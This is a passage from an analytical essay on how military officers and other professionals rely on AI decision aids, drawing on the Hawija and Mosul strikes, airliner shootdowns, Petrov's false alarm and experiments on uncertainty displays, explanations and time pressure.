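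Wolf also lets commanders weigh missed fighters against wrongly flagged civilians when they set a system's cut-off score. In his example, the strictest setting is right 99% of the time but misses half of the real fighters. A looser setting finds more fighters but wrongly flags more civilians. This trade-off is reasonable for deciding whom to investigate. It is much harder to defend if the officer has only the score, because the officer ought to doubt the status of every civilian the looser setting adds to the list.

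Armies also use numerical limits for harm to bystanders. A "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" is the number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher-level approval. Dorsey (2025) objects in *Proportionality under Pressure* that such a number can turn a legal judgement into arithmetic, and that commanders may stay close to the first estimate they see even when new information suggests a different one. A limit can still help decide who has to approve a strike, but it doesn't protect bystanders if the estimate leaves out the main danger.

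### What makes a second source independent

A second source is useful to the extent that it would disagree when the first one is wrong. This can be put in terms of odds, the chance that an alert is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds after confirmation = odds before × (a / b)

Here a is the chance that the second source confirms a correct alert, and b is the chance that it confirms a false one. Suppose the officer asks a colleague to look at the same drone picture, with the box and label already on it. The colleague confirms 95% of correct alerts (a = 0.95) but also 80% of false ones (b = 0.80), so her agreement raises the chance that the alert is right from 27% to only about 30%. A scout who can see the vehicle from a nearby hill confirms 90% of correct alerts and 5% of false ones, so the scout's agreement raises the chance from 27% to 87%.

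Two sources are independent if their errors have different causes. A colleague who checks a scout's identification may be just as competent as the scout, but if she looks through the same haze from the same angle and already knows how the object was labelled, she could make the same error for the same reason. An officer can ask whether the two sources use different sensors, whether the second person formed a view before learning of the first result, and whether one decoy could fool both. Two intelligence reports that come from the same informant count as one.

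Wolf describes two ways for an operator to catch a system's mistakes. The operator can recheck the data the system used and ask whether the result looks right, or check a feature the system has not used. He doubts that anyone could retrace the whole classification in the time military operations usually allow, so a new feature seems more promising, but it has to separate the system's mistakes from its successes.

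Wolf's example is Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to a disputed report in *+972 Magazine*, rated Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. Operators reportedly checked only that the proposed target was male. Suppose a list of 100 people includes ten civilians, nine of them men. The check removes one woman and leaves nine civilians among 99 people, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 9%. Checking whether each man had carried weapons or given orders would take longer but could catch many more mistakes.

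### Secondary explosions at Hawija and Mosul

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the Iraqi city of Hawija. The explosives stored there blew up and destroyed homes well beyond the target. A Dutch commission of inquiry puts the civilian death toll at 70 or more, and researchers cited by The Intercept (2022) counted at least 85.

The planners had used a collateral damage estimate, which a computer program calculates from inputs such as the weapon, the target's structure, its surroundings and the time of day. According to the Dutch inquiry (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025), the American manual for these estimates stated the method's main flaw: it "does not account for secondary explosions", because nobody can measure or predict them consistently. The manual told commanders to add their own experience and judgement to the calculation.

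Much was known before the strike. Intelligence staff had located the site in December 2014, watched it until May, and concluded from four reports that it was both a car-bomb factory and a weapons store. Three residential districts formed a half circle around it, and people, including families displaced by the war, also lived in the industrial zone. According to the inquiry's addendum (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026)), the intelligence services missed how much explosive was inside.

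The Dutch officers who could veto a strike had authority to approve only those expected to kill no civilians, and the estimate for this one was zero. The quantity of explosives was therefore an input that could reverse the decision, and a rough range would have been enough to show it. The distance at which a blast causes a given level of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the amount of explosive, so with a hundred times as much explosive, the same damage extends only about 4.6 times as far. A planner who knew only that the amount was between 200 kilograms and 20 tonnes could have drawn a circle on a map for each figure and checked whether the larger one contained homes.

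The American chief of targets disagreed. In emails that The Intercept quotes, he wrote that his staff had spent hours reworking the target to make the estimate "executable", and that secondary effects were "impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy". But using a different bomb, fuse or angle of attack changes only the bomb's own effects, not what was stored in the sheds. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch, a former Pentagon adviser, replied that planners could at least have known that explosives were present and roughly how large an explosion they might cause. Her argument seems stronger, because the decision required a plausible range rather than an accurate forecast. An email from the Dutch foreign ministry put the stock at probably more than 18,000 kilograms, but it dates from the month of the strike and may have been written afterwards.

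Some of those involved recognised the flaw. Airwars, a group that monitors air strikes, reports that the Dutch officer with the veto knew the damage could exceed the estimate. According to DutchNews.nl's *Defence ministry was aware Hawija bombing was risky* (2020), military chiefs went ahead because they judged the expected knock-on effect "not excessive" for the military advantage. The Dutch also moved the attack from 9 p.m. to midnight, which the inquiry considered careful. The later hour could protect people who only worked in the area, but it would do little for those who slept there.

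The inquiry concluded that the American commander had knowingly taken a risk because he gave great weight to stopping car bombs, which often killed many civilians. The decision could have been defensible if he had considered how bad the explosion might be. The inquiry found few records of the damage estimate, so it is hard to tell whether anyone ran it with larger quantities of explosives.

The Dutch veto also provided little independent check. The officers who held it had limited access to the American intelligence and sometimes saw it by looking over a colleague's shoulder. At the command centre in Qatar, the Netherlands had an air force liaison officer for intelligence, but no legal adviser and nobody from its military intelligence service to judge how good the intelligence was. A second approval adds little if the person giving it has to rely on the first person's information.

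The planners in Mosul knew much less. On 17 March 2017, an American-led coalition dropped one bomb on two Islamic State snipers on the upper floor of a house. Isler (2017), the US Air Force general who investigated the strike, reports in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* that the bomb alone should have damaged at most 16 to 20% of the building. But it set off explosives that the militants had placed in the house, which had more than four times the bomb's explosive power. The house collapsed, killing 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors, and four more died next door.

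Isler concluded that the officer who approved the strike did not know about the civilians or the explosives and could not have predicted what happened. Iraqi soldiers had watched the district for three days, and coalition sensors covered it too, but neither had detected civilians entering the house. Both had the same blind spot, because fighters had knocked holes in the walls between buildings to move people and weapons unseen from outside. Task & Purpose, a military news site, quotes Isler as saying that nobody saw explosives go in but that there had been "multiple opportunities" for that to happen.

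The coalition had seen fighters plant bombs in the area and drive families from their homes, and those families had to be sheltering somewhere. If the officer had asked what would happen if this house contained explosives or families, the answer would have changed the decision. But the same question applied to almost every house in the district, and this was the sixth of 81 weapon engagements in support of Iraqi troops that day. The officer's judgement is much harder to fault than the judgement at Hawija, where the danger came from the very thing that made the site a target, because nothing pointed to this particular house in Mosul. That finding, however, comes from a military investigating its own strike.

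### Airliners and a false missile warning

A missile crew in eastern Ukraine shot down Malaysia Airlines flight 17 in July 2014, killing 298 people. In January 2020 an Iranian crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing 176. If Holland Michel is right that both crews knew their equipment received no air traffic control data, they knew about the flaw but did not take it into account when they decided to fire. Both relied on the claim that the aircraft was hostile. Without air traffic data, it could plausibly have been a scheduled airliner, and in the Iranian case other airliners had already left the same airport that morning. No crew would knowingly fire at an airliner, so the missing data was decisive, and the crews needed to ask someone who had it.

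There were problems besides the missing data. Iranian investigators said the crew near Tehran had not realigned their radar after moving it, which made the airliner seem to be flying in a different direction. They also said the operator fired after failing to reach his superiors. Under the last step of the test, he would not have fired when he couldn't get through. How much time such crews have to check is a separate problem.

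In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radar had detected nothing. He reported a false alarm, and the cause turned out to be sunlight reflecting off clouds.

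Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. His choice still made sense at those odds, because reporting an attack could have started a nuclear war, and ground radar, which was independent of the satellites, would have detected any real missiles within minutes. But his argument about the number of missiles depended on an assumption about American strategy. If the United States had opened with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts, he would have been wrong.

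An operator's judgement of whether a warning is plausible is only as reliable as the expectations behind it. The Iranian crew were on duty a few hours after their country had fired missiles at bases housing American troops, and they were expecting retaliation, so a hostile object in the sky would have seemed entirely plausible to them. An operator who finds an output believable has not confirmed it, because their expectations may also make a false alarm convincing.

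### Whether people will say "I don't know"

The last step of the test requires a person to hold back when the evidence is insufficient. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that tested whether people do this. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also consult an AI model. The researchers had chosen questions that this model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would not be a sensible way to get the right answer.

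In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those with access to it declined 6%. A second experiment used prepared wrong answers to rule out technical failures, and the rates were 44% and 3%.

The next three experiments added money for some participants, who gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The share of questions they declined was as follows:

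| Experiment | No payment, without AI | No payment, with AI | Payment, without AI | Payment, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Reminder before every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Payment made people somewhat more cautious, and they asked for advice less often when it was optional, but they remained far less cautious than people without AI. The advice also made people more confident and less accurate. In the third experiment, unpaid participants' average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it. Across the last three experiments, unpaid participants got about 9% of the questions right with AI and 27.5% without it, so some must have given up correct answers for the model's wrong ones.

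Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only if a participant was more than 50% likely to be right. In the last experiment, paid participants with AI got 14% of questions right, declined 7% and got 79% wrong, losing about six and a half cents per question on average. Those without AI lost less than one cent. Most participants with AI would have done better to decline every question.

Answering film trivia for ten cents is very different from targeting, and the participants were not trained operators. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not test advice that is usually right. With such advice, answering more often could be an improvement. But the results suggest that seeing an answer on the screen can make people feel they know enough to decide, even when it adds nothing. An officer who would have said "I can't tell what that vehicle is" before the label appeared may not say so afterwards.

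### When nobody can tell in advance what will matter

The test only covers flaws somebody has thought of, which is a serious objection to it. The ICRC warns that learned systems are more prone to failures that no test can anticipate, and that one error can carry through every later step. Before a disaster, the input that should be varied may be one of hundreds, or not on anyone's list, even if it is easy to name afterwards.

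One reply is that the officer can ask what would happen if the output were wrong, for example "What if this is not a military vehicle?", without knowing how the model might fail. If a family would die, the officer needs a second source. An independent source also offers some protection against unknown flaws, because it is unlikely to share them. For lethal decisions, though, an error would nearly always matter, so the test no longer separates important flaws from unimportant ones and becomes a general demand to confirm every target. This is close to what the ICRC wants, but armies that hoped the software would save time may object.

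Past checks can also give a rough idea of how often unforeseen errors occur. If an army has compared 200 outputs with the truth and found eight errors that nobody had foreseen, it can allow for such errors in about 4% of outputs in similar conditions, on top of those it expects from known flaws. This estimate doesn't cover failures that appear only in new conditions.

Commanders can also choose actions that leave room for a mistake. According to the Dutch inquiry, a pilot in October 2014 had already released a laser-guided bomb when two unidentified vehicles appeared near the target, and he steered it onto waste ground. He needed to have picked a safe place for the bomb to land beforehand, but he didn't need to have predicted the vehicles. A smaller weapon or an attack away from houses can have the same advantage.

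It isn't clear that any of this would have saved the people in the house in Mosul. The two available sources shared a blind spot. Isler also argues that the bomb was a suitable size for the snipers and that leaving them in place would have led to unacceptable losses among the Iraqi troops. The surest protection would have been a rule against bombing houses in a district where displaced families might be hiding. The officer who approved the sixth strike of the morning could hardly have made such a rule, since it would have changed how the coalition fought the whole battle.

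## Showing a system's limits to the people who use it

An officer who receives dozens of labels a day can't question the developer about each one, so what the officer knows about a system's limits comes from training and from the screen. If the screen shows only "enemy vehicle", the label looks more certain than it is. The designer can add the age of the picture, the position error, the haze, the false alarm rate for tractors and the seasons in which the developers ran their tests. But the officer then has to find the one item that matters, and may stop reading any of them.

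Overloading people with information seems to be a real danger. A review of uncertainty displays by Australia's defence research organisation, DST Group, describes a target identification task in which people did worse when a symbol for uncertainty came with text about confidence than when they saw the symbol alone, perhaps because it was too much to take in. The ICRC asks for information of a "type, quality and quantity" that improves understanding in practice, but leaves designers to find out what that is.

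Asking users what they want to see may not lead designers to show a system's limits. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19 doctors about what a system for emergency decisions should show them. Seventeen wanted the recommended treatment and 15 wanted the probability that the patient would receive it, but only three wanted to know how well the model performed.

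One compromise is to show the limits that could change the decision at hand and keep the rest a click away. For a strike near houses, the screen would show the position error. This works only if the designer has foreseen the decision. Even then, an officer has to suspect a problem before clicking to see the other limits.

Designers can also choose the form in which they show a limit:

| Form | Example | What speaks for it |
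|---|---|---|
| A number | "27 of 100 alerts like this one were right" | It is short, and the officer can compare it with a threshold |
| A range | "Between 8% and 67% of such alerts are right" | It reveals how little anyone knows about the number |
| A picture of the doubt | A circle around the position, or an icon that fades | The officer takes it in at a glance, without looking away from the target |
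| A written warning | "Not tested in snow" | It can describe a limit that nobody has measured |
| An explanation | "Classified by turret and tracks" | The officer can check it against the picture |
| Information without a recommendation | Size, speed and direction, with no label | The officer has to form a judgement |

### Measuring appropriate reliance

To compare such designs, researchers typically ask people for a first answer, show them the machine's advice and let them revise their answer. Two measures are common. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the right one after seeing correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start with the right answer keep it after seeing wrong advice.

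Suppose an officer judges 100 vehicles in this way:

| First answer | Advice | Vehicles | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The officer's relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 70%. The advice raised the number of right answers from 70 to 79. But the advice was right 80 times, so the officer would have done slightly better by always following it.

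Neither measure means much without the other. Someone who follows all advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores it all scores the reverse. Someone who follows 40% of the advice they disagree with, whether it is right or wrong, scores 40% and 60%. If people can't tell good advice from bad, their two scores will add up to about 100%, so only a higher total, such as the officer's 130%, is a sign of discernment.

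The last row of the table counts towards neither measure. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also shows this in its classification of possible outcomes. But a mistake that the person and the machine share may be the most dangerous kind, because the officer sees no disagreement that would prompt a second look.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, used these measures with 223 dermatologists, who classified pictures of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The dermatologists corrected 139 of 1,384 wrong first answers after right advice (10%) and kept 487 of 569 right first answers after wrong advice (86%). These rates total 96%, which is below 100% because the dermatologists gave way to advice they disagreed with more often when it was wrong (14%) than when it was right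 (10%). Küper and colleagues report slightly stronger reliance on right advice by another measure, but these counts suggest that the dermatologists mostly kept their first answer whatever the advice. Their accuracy improved by about one percentage point.

### Telling users how reliable the system is

In the 2000s, Canadian defence researchers studied a device meant to prevent friendly fire. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken. A soldier should be much more hesitant to shoot if only two in three people who send no reply are enemies than if nearly all of them are.

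Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people carry out a simulated version of this task, with and without the device. They varied the device's reliability and told half of the participants what it was. They worked out how ready each person was to fire from the enemies and friends that person shot, and compared this with the level of readiness that would have been best given the device's actual reliability. According to *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant's (2009) summary of the research programme, participants had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves, but those who were told it relied on the device appropriately. How much people relied on the device was closely related to their trust in it but not to what they believed about its reliability, so a person can apparently accept a figure without acting on it.

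A later experiment in the programme tested ways to display the device's reliability. People were better at telling friends from enemies when an icon became fainter as reliability fell. They also relied on the device more appropriately when one symbol showed both the identification and its reliability than when the two were shown separately.

It is less clear that people benefit from knowing which way a system errs. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 young adults at a Canadian university look for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. A recogniser drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It was right about 83% of the time at both of its settings, but made different mistakes:

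| Setting | False alarms, images without a mine | Missed mines |
|---|---|---|
| Low false alarm rate | 12% | 22% |
| High false alarm rate | 24% | 10% |

The researchers told half of the participants which setting was in use. Those who weren't told reported more mines at the high setting, although mines were no more common. The informed participants' readiness to report a mine hardly changed between the settings, and they trusted the recogniser more, but they were not significantly better at telling mines from other objects. After some practice, participants were right 84% of the time without the recogniser, compared with 81% and 82% with it. The participants were novices, and trained sonar operators might notice more of the recogniser's errors.

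The informed participants also received a figure that was hard to use. Their instructions mentioned false alarms on 24% of "the trials", but that rate applied only to images without a mine. As with the rocket launchers, the share of alerts that are right is more useful. At the high setting this share was 45 in 57, or 79%, but it would have been less than 4% if only one image in a hundred had contained a mine. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future experiments show people the share of correct alerts instead.

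Another Canadian experiment seems to contradict the sonar one. It gave soldiers a detector that was more likely to highlight one side's fighters than the other's. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Justin Hollands reports that soldiers who knew about this bias followed it more, whereas knowledge made the sonar participants less easily swayed. The results may differ because a detector that finds enemies more readily than friends gives soldiers some reason to follow it, since a figure it highlights is somewhat more likely to be an enemy. In the sonar task, a high false alarm rate was a reason to discount the rectangles. In both cases the user still has to work out how far to adjust, and a soldier who adjusts too far will shoot at a friend because the detector highlighted him.

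### Pictures of doubt

A picture can be a natural way to show uncertainty about position. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2014) mentions improvements in locating submarines and in identifying radar contacts, and notes that both were spatial tasks. A circle on a map directly shows where a vehicle might be, but it is less obvious how an officer should interpret a blurred outline when the uncertainty is about whose side the vehicle is on.

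Maria Riveiro and colleagues tested the effect of displaying uncertainty in an air defence task, in *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014). They divided 22 experienced air traffic operators into two groups, which identified aircraft from uncertain sensor data and ranked them by priority. One group's display showed the accuracy of readings by line thickness, uncertain positions by semi-transparent circles, and the quality of each track by a number between 0 and 1. This group needed fewer attempts to settle on an identity and took no longer than the other group, but it was not significantly more accurate or confident.

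The operators who saw the uncertainty also classed more aircraft as hostile or suspect. The researchers suggest that experts assume the worst when they are unsure and safety is at stake. This is reasonable if "suspect" leads to a closer look, but alarming if it leads to a missile launch, since the law requires commanders to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian. Showing uncertainty to make operators more careful could therefore make them more likely to fire. The experiment had so few operators that it could easily have missed a modest change in accuracy in either direction.

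A more recent US Army study, *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), also found that such a display could weaken soldiers' caution. The researchers drew on work showing that people understand "1 out of 10" better than a percentage, and that even experts often misread error bars, a common way to draw a range. In virtual reality, soldiers watched a figure walk towards them and decided from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. Some trials showed a threat estimate above the figure, as a bar that filled up or a row of ten dots, and others showed no estimate. The researchers expected the estimates to improve accuracy and the dots to work best, but neither display made much difference to the overall error rate.

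The estimates did change soldiers' answers when a figure with clear camouflage started far away. Without an estimate, about 18% of their "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" ones, so they were fairly careful about calling someone an enemy. With the ten dots, 33% of their "enemy" answers were wrong. The bar also removed the difference between the two error rates. These figures are rough because they come from 29 soldiers in a game that rewarded speed. But they suggest that soldiers rely on an estimate most when they can't see well, and the same poor view may make camera-based software less accurate.

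Experiments with health workers have had mixed results too. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, a randomised trial, pharmacists checked whether mock prescriptions were filled correctly. Those who saw only an AI model's verdicts tended to rely on them too much. Those who also saw the model's uncertainty rejected correctly filled prescriptions that it had advised them to accept more often than pharmacists who saw only verdicts or had no AI. Showing uncertainty therefore seems to have replaced some automation bias with algorithm aversion.

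A 2026 review of research on AI in medicine, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found two studies of showing users how certain a system is. In one, clinicians made better diagnoses when they could see the system's certainty, but did worse when it was high, and they may have stopped checking the system's output. A high score is most dangerous when the model is poorly calibrated, so an army that can't confirm the calibration in current conditions might do better to hide the score.

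A single score also doesn't show why the system is uncertain. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* criticises medical systems for merging two kinds of uncertainty that call for different actions. In the officer's case, one kind comes from the picture, for example because dust hides half the vehicle. The other comes from the model, perhaps because its training data included few vehicles of this type. A second drone could help with the dust. If the training data is the problem, more pictures may only produce the same wrong label, and the officer should ask a human analyst. Two short labels, "poor image" and "unfamiliar object", would be more useful than a figure of 60%, if the software can tell the two apart. According to the same paper, clinicians often misinterpret or ignore displayed uncertainty.

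### Written warnings

A sentence is the easiest way to tell users about a limit. Sometimes it is the only way, because nobody can calculate a percentage for a warning such as "the enemy may have started using decoys last week".

*But it sounded confident*, a 2026 study of medical advice from a chatbot, tested disclaimers and tentative wording. The disclaimers made people somewhat more willing to seek a second opinion, but the effect depended heavily on the medical scenario. Tentative wording had little effect. Participants generally rated the chatbot as confident whichever tone it used, so software that writes "this may be a tank" could leave much the same impression as if it had written "this is a tank".

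A specific warning, such as "This model often confuses tractors with armoured cars", is likely to help more than a general one, especially if it appears only when the model reports an armoured car near farms. An officer who sees the same warning under every label will probably stop noticing it.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation gives the officer something to check, which a score doesn't. If the software reports that it relied on a turret and the picture shows no turret, the label is probably wrong. But a wrong label can come with an explanation as easily as a right one, and a person who doesn't check the explanation may find the label more convincing because of it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people tended to believe long, plausible-sounding explanations without closely checking whether they were accurate or consistent.

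In their review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) found that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users, but often do not improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. In a meta-analysis cited in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people likewise performed about equally well with and without explanations. Romeo and Conti see more promise in getting users to make an effort to verify outputs, since those who do so are less complacent about wrong advice, and they recommend explanations that encourage this.

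An average of no effect can hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that pointed to features of a case with explanations that included examples. People who saw examples corrected more of their wrong answers after right advice than people who saw only features. But those who saw examples also kept fewer of their right answers after wrong advice than people who got no explanation. Each effect could be as small as about 1 point or as large as 25 points or more. This is the pattern to expect if examples simply make people follow advice more often.

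Some studies report improvements in reliance that may not mean people got better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations improved people's ability to tell the two apart.

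Appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at spotting errors. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and an explanation makes people follow its advice, right or wrong, five percentage points more often. Following more right advice raises appropriate reliance by 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, and following more wrong advice lowers it by 0.2 × 5 = 1 point, for a net gain of three points. For the rocket-launcher alerts, of which only 27% were right, the same increase in trust would lower appropriate reliance by about 2.3 points. Explanations that helped in an army's tests under easy conditions could therefore do harm in the field.

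The same experiment also split up the advice to show people what the system had concluded from each type of input. In this case, the people who saw the separate parts overrode wrong advice less often, although an officer might hope that seeing them would reveal disagreements, for example between a heat camera and a radio intercept.

Mastrianni and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it. This may be because checking an explanation takes effort, which people are more willing to make when a task is difficult or the reward is high. Expertise may also matter. The 2026 medical review describes a study in which explanations helped experts when the system was unsure, but did not help non-experts. For example, an imagery analyst who reads "classified by turret and tracks" knows what a turret looks like from above, but a duty officer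 may not.

Showing people the evidence itself may be more useful than giving them explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence. But an explanation is another output of the system, and in many cases nobody knows how faithfully it describes what the model did. An officer who can see the original picture is at least able to disagree with the system. On the present evidence, an army should expect explanations to make its officers more trusting, unless they know enough to check the system's output and are in the habit of doing so.

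### Information without a recommendation

If recommendations mislead people, a designer could leave them out. The officer's screen would show the vehicle's size, speed and direction, and perhaps a comparison with known types, but not the word "enemy".

Mastrianni and colleagues tried a medical version of this with 35 clinicians (20 in surgery, ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care). They listened to 12 simulated cases of injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In three cases, they had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the findings as they came in and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation on each treatment at the end. The researchers simulated the AI and made three of every 12 recommendations wrong.

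With information and recommendations, the odds of a right decision were 1.80 times as high as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance (0.79 to 1.98). The direct comparison between the two kinds of support was also inconclusive (1.44, with an interval from 0.96 to 2.14), so it remains uncertain whether adding recommendations works better than giving information alone.

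Some of the apparent advantage probably didn't come from the recommendations. Many participants settled on their final answer before any recommendation appeared. These answers were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in cases with information alone, although the displays were identical up to that point. The recommendations could have affected the 64% only by leading people to abandon wrong early answers, which happened just 16 times. The rest of the gap may be due to chance or to differences between the cases.

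The clinicians seemed somewhat better than the dermatologists at telling good advice from bad. When the recommendation was right, they corrected 15 of 66 wrong early answers (23%), and when it was wrong, they kept 29 of 31 right early answers (94%). The two rates add up to about 116%, but the sum would have been close to 100% if four more people had followed wrong advice.

Several participants used the recommendations to challenge their own views. An emergency physician found even a wrong one useful "because it forces me to stop and think". Twelve participants ignored the recommendations, and some worried about legal trouble if they went against them. An officer who rejects an attack warning might have a similar worry.

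Information can bias a decision even without a recommendation. A surgical resident in the experiment pointed out that the display could emphasise the wrong finding. If the officer's screen highlights that a vehicle came from a certain district, the highlighting implies that the vehicle is an enemy's, and the assumption behind this is harder to see than if the screen had labelled the vehicle "enemy".

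Designers can also show advice only to people who ask for it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this with recommendations and with a bare rating of how similar two faces were. Showing either kind of advice on request did not significantly improve overall performance compared with showing it automatically. People who asked for advice followed it, right or wrong, more often than people who saw it automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. Those who didn't ask avoided some of the system's mistakes but missed some of its corrections.

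Such a result need not count as a failure for an army, because overall performance treats every error alike, and shelling a family because of a wrong label is much worse than sending a second drone to look at a real armoured car. If officers who judged the picture before seeing the label wrongly attacked fewer civilian vehicles and overlooked more military ones, the design could be worth having even though they made as many errors in total. The shift can also go the other way, as it did for the operators in Riveiro's experiment, so an army needs to count the two kinds of error separately before choosing a display.

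## Whether there is time to understand

Checking an output takes time, whether an officer calls up the original picture, asks an imagery analyst or waits for a second drone. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs a day, and a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work ten hours. Together they have 12,000 minutes, or 12 minutes per output. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, they can check about 267 outputs a day, leaving about 733 unchecked.

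Some hours will be busier than average. If half the outputs arrive within two hours, the reviewers have less than five minutes for each of those. If one commander then has to approve all 1,000 within ten hours, the commander has 36 seconds for each, however thorough the reviewers were.

The headquarters can respond in four ways:

- It can act on fewer outputs and drop those that nobody has checked.
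- It can add reviewers. It would need 75, all with training and access to the intelligence.
- It can make the checks shallower.
- It can do part of the checking in advance, for example by confirming what the buildings on a list are used for before the fighting starts.

Shallower checks let reviewers look at every output, but they can also let through many more errors. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong. A 45-minute check catches 90% of the wrong ones, a 12-minute check catches half, and neither rejects a correct output. If the reviewers spend 12 minutes on every output, the army acts on 950, of which 50 are wrong. If they spend 45 minutes on each of 267 outputs and the army drops the rest, it acts on about 243, of which about three are wrong. With the quick checks, the army hits nearly four times as many real targets but makes more than 15 times as many mistakes.

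Reviewers could also look at every output for three minutes and spend the remaining 9,000 minutes fully checking the 200 most doubtful ones. This works only if the wrong outputs look doubtful, and a wrong output with a sharp picture and a high confidence score may not.

The 45 minutes is only an illustration. An analyst may need one minute to confirm a warship on open water, but several days of watching to find out who lives in a house.

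### Experts against a countdown

Time pressure could also change how people use the time they have. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half the images under a ten-second countdown.

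The researchers measured reliance by how far each expert moved towards the model's estimate, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). Someone who first said 20%, saw the model's 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The increase is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). Experts with more experience relied on the model less.

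Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often an expert was on the correct side of the 25% tumour-cell minimum for a common genetic test and then followed the model to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 judgements (7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without. In these cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes such mistakes more severe, but with 19 cases in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

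People who favour speed can also find support in this experiment. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With the model | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Experts who used the model under time pressure were, on average, slightly more accurate than experts who worked alone with no time limit. Practice may explain some of the difference, since they were seeing the images for the second time. The model was also less helpful for the decision about the genetic test. It moved experts across the 25% line to the correct side 29 times and to the wrong side 38 times.

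Pathologists normally make such estimates at a glance, so a ten-second limit burdens them less than it would an officer trying to work out who is in a house. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that in a real clinic the pressure comes from the number of waiting cases rather than from a clock on the screen. An officer with 300 unread labels is under similar pressure.

Earlier research on time pressure had mixed results. According to Rosbach and colleagues, a 2008 study found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, while a 2022 study found that they relied on it less. In 2022 Rastogi and colleagues had people predict students' performance with AI advice. Time limits made it harder for participants to move away from the model's prediction, though those who knew something about the subject were better at it. Other researchers found that time pressure did not change how strongly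 a suggested number influenced people's judgements of prices.

### When more time does not help

Cao and colleagues examined how time pressure affects people's agreement with AI recommendations, and Swaroop and colleagues also varied whether people decided before or after seeing the recommendation. In both studies, people chose from a fixed set of answers. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave people a task more like staff work. Their 393 participants played city councillors who had to decide whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water pollution case. They read seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay to justify their decision.

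Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could consult a language model (GPT-4o) that had access to the documents, throughout or only in the first or last third of their time. The score mainly counted valid arguments and references to the documents, and did not measure whether the decision was right.

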